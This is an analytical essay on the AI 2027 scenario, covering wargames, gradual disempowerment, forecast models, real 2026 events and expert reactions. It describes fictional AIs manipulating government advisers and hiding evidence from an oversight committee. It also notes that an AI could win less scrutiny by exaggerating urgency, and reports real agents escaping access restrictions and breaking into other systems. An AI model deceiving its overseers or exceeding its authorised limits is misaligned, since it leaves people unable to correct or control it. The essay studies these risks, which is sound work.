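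The exercise tested an open attack, which is closer to the takeovers by Clymer's U3 and Gwern's Clippy and almost the opposite of how Agent-5 operates. No AI advised the participants, so the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed biased advice. It does show that officials might lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI without help from the company that made it, which also causes trouble for the Oversight Committee in AI 2027.

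Another exercise, Two Moonshots, is closer to the committee's debate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report with the same main title, describes six runs of it. American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

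Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, and they did so without any persuasion from an AI. An AI seeking less scrutiny might only have to exaggerate how little time was left, and it could probably find officials who already agreed. Still, these were short exercises with invented facts, and real officials might hesitate more before setting aside procedures that protect them from blame.

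### Losing control of a state without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government might also lose control to AI even if no AI had an aim of its own. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the civil service. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, they can stop working, refuse orders or revolt. Elections matter too, but the paper suggests that this dependence may matter more.

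AI could reduce all of these kinds of dependence at once. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. It could use machines to police the streets and process benefit claims. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. They expect governments to adopt AI anyway, because it is cheaper and faster than human staff and because they fear falling behind other countries. Rulers may also like that an AI doesn't build its own following or refuse an order on principle.

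In this account, politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The United Arab Emirates announced plans in 2025 to use AI to help draft and revise its laws. As the system became more complicated, people would need more AI to understand it, and so would the officials who were supposed to supervise it. They would keep formal authority over decisions they no longer understood well enough to change.

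The state could protect people from changes in the economy by, for example, taxing AI companies and giving the money to people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. This would solve the immediate economic problem but make it more important for citizens to keep control of the state.

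*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, disputes the economic part of the argument. It argues that people would lose their wages, but capital owners would still earn income, and AI could invest their capital for them. This is a good objection to the claim that humans in general would become poor. It is less reassuring about politics, because the reply accepts that only a small fraction of people would own this capital. A government that depended on these owners for taxes might listen to them and ignore everyone else.

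If the argument is right, it removes one of the four requirements for losing control, since no AI needs a secret aim. It also makes detection much harder to define, because each AI could be doing what its users asked, and there might be no improper act to expose or misbehaving system to switch off. But nobody would be trying to hide the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI. Similarly, a government could have a ministry work without AI for a week and see which decisions its staff could no longer make.

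### Bureaucrats, courts, voters and rival AIs

Bureaucracy is a serious obstacle to a quick takeover. A president's decision has little effect until many other people carry it out, and they can delay it, ask for it in writing, or tell a journalist. An AI that had won over the cabinet would still have to deal with procurement officers and army lawyers. Kulveit and colleagues agree that human officials limit what a state can do, but argue that AI may replace them. Replacing them would probably take years, while in AI 2027 Agent-5 wins over most of the American government within a few months. Bureaucracy is therefore a stronger objection to AI 2027's timetable than to a slower loss of control.

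One advantage of courts is that each side looks for mistakes in the other's case. Since 2023, judges have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, sometimes after the opposing lawyers couldn't find the cases. Courts could also stop an official from letting an AI make a decision that the law reserves for a person. But somebody has to bring a case first, and following one-sided advice usually isn't illegal. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, where much of the evidence is secret and where Agent-5 gets most of its power.

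An election could replace officials who trust an AI, but AI 2027's race ending doesn't include one. An election would help less if both parties used the same AI, or if government departments could no longer function without it. Voters would also have to know that something was wrong, and in AI 2027 they are enjoying a booming economy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment greatly underestimate this kind of resistance. They describe societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, but he says history suggests that people would organise, argue and fight back. He expects some people to become attached to AI and others to resist it because they feel it is limiting their freedom. People might even react before AI had done much harm, as customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money because they expect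 it to fail. He calls a sudden social change caused by the expectation of very powerful AI a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome and that countries could react very differently. He is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues when he says they include only feedback that makes things worse. They discuss protest, regulation and attempts by one institution to restrain another, and explain why they think these might fail. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He expects it to make the future less predictable. A frightened government facing serious unrest might also give its AI more power over the police.

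Rival AIs could help by checking each other's advice, as Elara-3 does in Veld's scenario. If two AIs each missed 10% of misleading briefings, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. If similar training data and methods gave them the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get past both. An AI with different weaknesses, or a human expert, would protect an official better than a second, similar AI.

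Competition could also stop any one adviser from dominating a debate, since two politicians with equally persuasive AIs might largely cancel out each other's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AIs could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Equal access to the same AI wouldn't prevent this, so the two sides would need suppliers that were independent of each other.

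## AI 2027's dates and politics compared with events

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. (A superhuman AI researcher does for all AI research what the superhuman coder does for programming.) As of December 2026, all three dates are still in the future, but the scenario's predictions for 2025 and most of 2026 can now be checked. The team has also pushed its forecasts back, in July 2025 and around the turn of 2026, and then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026.

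### Why the team chose 2027

The team's most likely single year was earlier than its medians, the dates by which its members thought the chance had reached 50%. The medians are later because a new technology can't arrive before today but could take decades, so the later possibilities are spread over many more years.

Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman coder an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 28%, and the median falls in 2029. These numbers are invented, but the team's real forecasts have the same shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than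 stop using it for coding. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070.

Writing the story one period at a time, choosing the most probable next event each time, also favours early dates. If each of three stages will most likely take four months but could easily take two years, the story will finish in a year, although in reality at least one stage would probably run late. Alexander's announcement in Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

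### How the 2025 timelines model worked

The original model relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds at about four in five of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

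METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* expresses as growth of about 3.3 times a year. The AI 2027 team extended this trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need.

Next they allowed for the difference between test tasks and real work. A test usually has clear instructions and a program that scores the answer. An engineer at an AI company may have to work in a huge codebase, find out what a colleague wanted, and wait weeks to learn whether a decision was right. A second version of the model started from the date when AI would match the best humans on a set of short research tasks, then added the estimated time to close each of these gaps. The AI also had to become fast and cheap enough to count as superhuman.

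Finally, in the model, AI sped up the remaining research. If two years of ordinary research were left and AI doubled the pace halfway through, the second half would take six months, for a total of 18. The model actually had the pace rise gradually, so the result depended heavily on how much AI was already helping.

### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long technical critique, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". One of its main targets was the assumption that horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

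T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it was at the beginning.

This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable AI is today. If the horizon is now 15 minutes, reaching a working month of 167 hours takes about 9.4 doublings, or 31 months on this curve. Starting from a horizon about a thousand times shorter, less than a second, would add ten doublings but only another year. With a constant doubling time, those ten doublings would take more than four years. The forecast depends mostly on the curve's shape, which had little data to support it.

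titotal also showed that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly, and that a graph which the team had shared did not show what its own model produced. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which made its dates later.

The team still thinks that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Todd gives the usual reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months, so at some point the length of the task would stop mattering. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the change will begin or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. titotal's objection therefore counts more against the model's precision than against the idea behind it.

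### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 meant on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast. They averaged these figures by category and got between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarised as roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

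| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% coding horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Behind, partly because the team lowered its estimate for early 2025 |

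For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six. By this simple method, the valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace, even though the prediction was off by only about four months.

The 65% depends on several choices. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this method was a worse guide. The horizon result depends on which forecast is used. Progress was slightly faster than the model's central run, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the original graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, although they published the calculations so that others could check them.

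An average can also hide the most important measure, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario depends on that speedup, whereas a company's revenue could match the forecast exactly without causing an intelligence explosion. At the end of 2025, the speedup was one of the areas where reality was furthest from the scenario.

Most of the non-numerical predictions were largely accurate. *AI 2027* expected assistants that could order food or add up expenses in a spreadsheet, but it expected few people to use them. It also expected more specialised coding agents to quietly begin changing programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both predictions broadly right. They noted that by September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at an annual rate of over $500 million.

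If 65% were the right pace throughout, the dates would follow from simple arithmetic. The beginning and end of 2027 are about 21 and 33 months after the scenario's publication, so the equivalent dates would be

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

after publication. The rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure for the pace had risen from 65% to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

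### Later, then earlier

The team replaced its original model in December 2025. Isshiki's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates came from one model, and individual authors had different views. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

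Many people took this as a retreat. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said that others had also moved their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He added, in comments relayed by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay a complete change in society. But within a few months the team had moved its dates for the automation of research earlier again. Murray's point about inertia applies more to the period after research is automated, when an AI would have to deal with factories and government departments.

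The forecasts use several different milestones, so their dates are easy to confuse. The table gives each person's median.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
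| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | — |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. METR had updated its tests, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that horizons doubled every five and a half months, and they shortened this to four months and four and a half, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

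How much difference do these assumptions make? The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3 doublings.

If each doubling takes four months, this would take about 37 months and end in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, METR's original estimate, it would take about 65 months and end in late 2031. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

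AI 2027 predicts an earlier date than this calculation gives, partly because better AI should speed up the research behind the next doubling, and because long tasks should become easier once an AI has learned to plan and correct itself. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months and end in mid-2028. That is a year earlier than with a constant doubling time, and the whole difference comes from assuming that doublings get faster, which titotal criticised.

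The measure is also becoming less useful. METR says measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The team doesn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

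They prefer the second method. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up beyond normal human speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made these programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

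which gives May 2028.

The starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The same calculation would give May 2029 if the true speed-up were 1.2 times and September 2027 if it were four times. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that their three methods gave similar dates, but all three mostly extend recent trends and could fail if those trends changed.

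### The November 2026 revision

The largest change came after METR examined Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing training data, computing figures and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

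Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It guessed, but was very unsure, that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of that help still came from people using AI as an assistant.

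Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. The number is easy to reconstruct. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

They calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. It had been well behind at the end of 2025, and now it worried them most. In August, the same team had put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both claims can be true, because the August figure covered many kinds of prediction, while the November one covered only how much AI was speeding up AI development at one company.

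Their post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 would still be a few months behind the scenario's date of August.

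Lifland and colleagues reached this forecast in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate at which AI's judgement about research was improving gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much faster AI made them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

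The last result is the most striking and probably the least reliable. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Out of 10,000 simulated futures, fewer than 400 would pass the filter, and these would tend to have the most extreme assumptions. Those assumptions might be right, or the model might be wrong about how AI speeds up research. The authors considered several explanations for their mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

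Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR gave little weight to employees' estimates that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered quickly in informal polls and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

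Given these reservations, AI's real contribution could easily be smaller than 1.7. Still, METR had much better access than earlier researchers studying the question from outside a company, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also points out that unreleased models matter, because from public models alone one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

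### What other forecasters thought

People outside the AI 2027 team often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and it would have been more accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. Todd's own predictions from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

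This is a good reason not to dismiss *AI 2027* just because most forecasters disagreed with it. It is weaker evidence that a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027, since people can underestimate benchmark progress for 18 months and still be right that automating all research is much harder.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts of AI progress with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening. He thinks the tests are biased because they include only tasks that a program can score, which leaves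 out much of what makes real work difficult.

Naam's data address the second step of the original model, the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work, which the team estimated largely by judgement. But his data come from different companies than METR's, with hardly any from Anthropic because it had not published enough detail. AI could also speed up research considerably while failing at most long tasks, if people gave it the short ones and checked the results. METR's account of Anthropic fits this quite well. The disagreement is about whether AI can go from assisting researchers to replacing them within a year, which neither Naam's horizons nor METR's estimate can settle.

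Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised if, by the end of 2028, nothing close to one existed and nobody had tried to slow down. He criticises people who changed their minds dramatically because of METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thought AIs might be able to take over within six to 12 months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, several months after superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

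By December 2026, *AI 2027*'s dates still looked too early, but by less than many people had thought at the start of the year. This could quickly change again. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in three months, mostly because of one report about one company.

### How the politics compare

In AI 2027, the US government "wakes up" in early 2027, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and makes most of its important decisions later that year. Many of the equivalent real decisions came earlier.

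| In *AI 2027* | In reality, up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Late 2026: the Pentagon quietly begins to buy more from OpenBrain | Summer 2025: the Pentagon announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| July 2027: OpenBrain's competitors ask for rules to slow it down, but the President supports it | September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive asks the whole industry to slow down, and the President disagrees |
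| October 2027: a leaked memo reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and the company keeps using it | August and September 2026: companies publish reports on agents that broke out of their controls, and pause some training |
| October 2027: the President creates the Oversight Committee | September 2026: the President and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| November 2027: the President rejects a treaty to pause development | September 2026: the United States and China agree to hold talks |

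AI 2027's fictional Oversight Committee and the real White House Accord on Super Intelligence are both responses to public alarm about AI companies. The committee can vote to stop using a particular AI, while the accord leaves that decision to the companies. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

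The accord therefore gives officials less power than the fictional committee has. But it calls for outside auditors, who could help with the committee's greatest weakness, its dependence on OpenBrain for information. An auditor with proper access might have found the evidence Agent-4 was hiding, or at least told the committee how little the company knew. The real auditors' usefulness will depend on what the companies let them see. Anthropic was able to redact most of METR's best evidence from the public report, even though it had invited METR in.

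Real diplomacy has also gone further than in the scenario. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help if each government blamed the other for an attack by an AI, the problem that divided participants in RAND's exercise. But neither country agreed to limit what its companies build, so the talks are much closer to the scenario's failed overtures than to the treaty in Plan A.

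The companies' behaviour differs most from the scenario. Unlike OpenBrain, OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents misbehaved. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training in August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

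These companies had stronger evidence than the committee, since some of the agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. The pauses were also limited, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

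In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, urged the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei later wrote an essay setting out what he thought AI legislation should include, and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. *AI 2027*, in which only the weaker companies want limits, did not anticipate that several company leaders would ask for them and the President would refuse. Competition could still produce the same result, because a company that supports a general slowdown may continue at full speed until everyone else agrees to one.

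The scenario looks more accurate on secrecy. Anthropic's best models in autumn 2026 were internal, as Agent-2 is in the story, and they were the main evidence that progress had accelerated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast development was going. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was causing the acceleration would give other developers "a road map" for going faster.

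His argument is similar to OpenBrain's reason for keeping Agent-2 secret, and it has the same disadvantage, since information that could help a competitor may also be what an official needs to judge how much time is left. But METR, an independent organisation, saw the evidence and could tell the public that the company had removed it. No outside group does this in *AI 2027* before the whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*.

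Cybersecurity is bringing the government and the companies closer together, as the team expected. In early December 2026, according to Mowshowitz, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Mowshowitz was still waiting for clearer facts. The known cooperation so far is about defending computer systems, and there is no public sign of anything like China's theft of Agent-2 in the story. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the AI itself.

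## How politicians, experts and the public responded

Seven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read it. There is no public evidence, though, that he or anyone else in the administration changed a policy because of it. Most experts who responded argued about how fast AI would improve and said much less about whether an AI could gain control of a government by advising it.

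### What Vance said

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat opened by asking how fast the AI revolution was really happening and whether AI might destroy humans. The newspaper's headline on 15 May was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

Vance was Douthat's guest a few days later. According to the episode listing for The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, they discussed immigration, the courts and trade, and spent only a few minutes near the end on Vance's worries about AI. Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest but didn't give its title, which may be why later accounts differ. Antena 3, relaying the *Guardian*, reported that he "appeared" to refer to *AI 2027*, while tportal's Croatian article *Autor zlokobnog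 scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reported that he had read it and was seriously worried.

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to AI controlled by China.

The majority on *AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee reasons in much the same way when it votes to keep using Agent-4. But Vance had made this argument before the scenario came out, telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which fits the scenario's warnings, but many other people had been asking for the same thing.

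On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to reach superintelligence by automating their own research. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of this automation by the end of 2028.

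Kokotajlo told the senators that people at these companies now manage AIs as they would manage employees. Once AI did all the research, he said, those people would be more like the board of directors of an all-AI company, relying on AI-written explanations of what was happening. He was describing nominal authority without using a fictional company or president. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, an example he did not have in 2025, and said a company with automated research could have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger.

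Kokotajlo seems to expect his influence to come after the senators' hearing. According to tportal, he thinks an American president will one day panic about AI, and he hopes ideas such as Plan A will be part of the public debate by then.

### Press and public attention

A well-known rival to *AI 2027* is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Published the same month, it argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The two teams wrote in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that both works had found many more readers than they expected. Prospect called the essay "much less hyped" than Kokotajlo's warnings.

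Much of the press coverage focused on the predicted date and on human extinction. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* mentioned the AI's takeover of governments only in the phrase "outfoxing world leaders". *OpenAI-Aussteiger Kokotajlo*, in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, gave the politics more space. It described AI spreading through government and the military, and pointed out that in the slowdown ending, a small group controls a superintelligence, which leaves open who should hold power in a democracy.

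Many Americans share the fear behind the scenario. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or ever. The result supports the institute's campaign, and mentioning control in the question may have made people think about losing it. People can also support a delay without caring enough to change their vote.

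### Bengio's recommendation and Marcus's criticism

The best-known scientist to recommend *AI 2027* was Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a comment that AI Futures Project displays near the top of the scenario, he wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions and picture the possible effects of new risks. He recommended reading it and thinking about it, but didn't say its dates were right or its plot was probable.

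Others agreed with the prediction. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years matched his best guess. He thought humans would most likely lose control in 2028, and considered the difference from the scenario's date of late 2027 hardly worth discussing. Harms was speaking for himself. MIRI had been warning about superintelligence for many years before the scenario was published.

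Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, liked AI 2027's aim of getting people to prepare, but in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* he called the result "a work of fiction, not a work of science". His main complaint was that it introduces each new agent without really explaining how anyone could build it. For example, Agent-2 improves by training on huge amounts of data from other AIs. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Marcus argued that nobody knows how to check invented data about a drone war between India and Pakistan, or about the effects of a 30% tariff on the world economy.

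This objection applies more to Agent-5's political advice than to its programming. An AI could become a superhuman coder by practising on problems with clear answers, but a president deciding whether to risk a war needs judgement about one-off events. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 learns politics quickly, partly from OpenBrain's internal messages, which would teach it more about office politics than about wars. However, human advisers also get little feedback on such decisions, and an AI would only need to seem better than them.

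Marcus also tried to estimate the scenario's probability. He supposed that it required eight unlikely events, gave each a 5% chance and multiplied the chances to get about one in 26 billion. The 5% figure was invented, and it largely determines the result. With a 50% chance for each event, the same calculation gives one in 256. He also treated the events as independent, which real ones would not be.

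His predictions about AI agents have had mixed results. He doubted they would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and at that point AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. He also thought it far more likely that agents would remain demonstrations "for years", but Claude Code was a commercial success within months, and by 2026 AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

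After Kokotajlo's team moved its forecasts later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Marcus argued that America had built its national policy on a mistaken belief that AGI was close. The agreement didn't last, because Kokotajlo's team moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026.

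### Slow diffusion and real-world inertia

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, doubted the scenario partly because of the inertia of the real world. According to Antena 3, he also said AI would first need many more practical skills that worked in complex, real situations.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed version of this argument. Berkman Klein Center's *ai normal technology* (2025) quotes them as saying that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact". In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that a more capable model has no effect on society by itself. A company has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations may have to change their structure or the law. Each stage takes time, which a more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten. American air traffic control still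 uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the cost of this is obvious.

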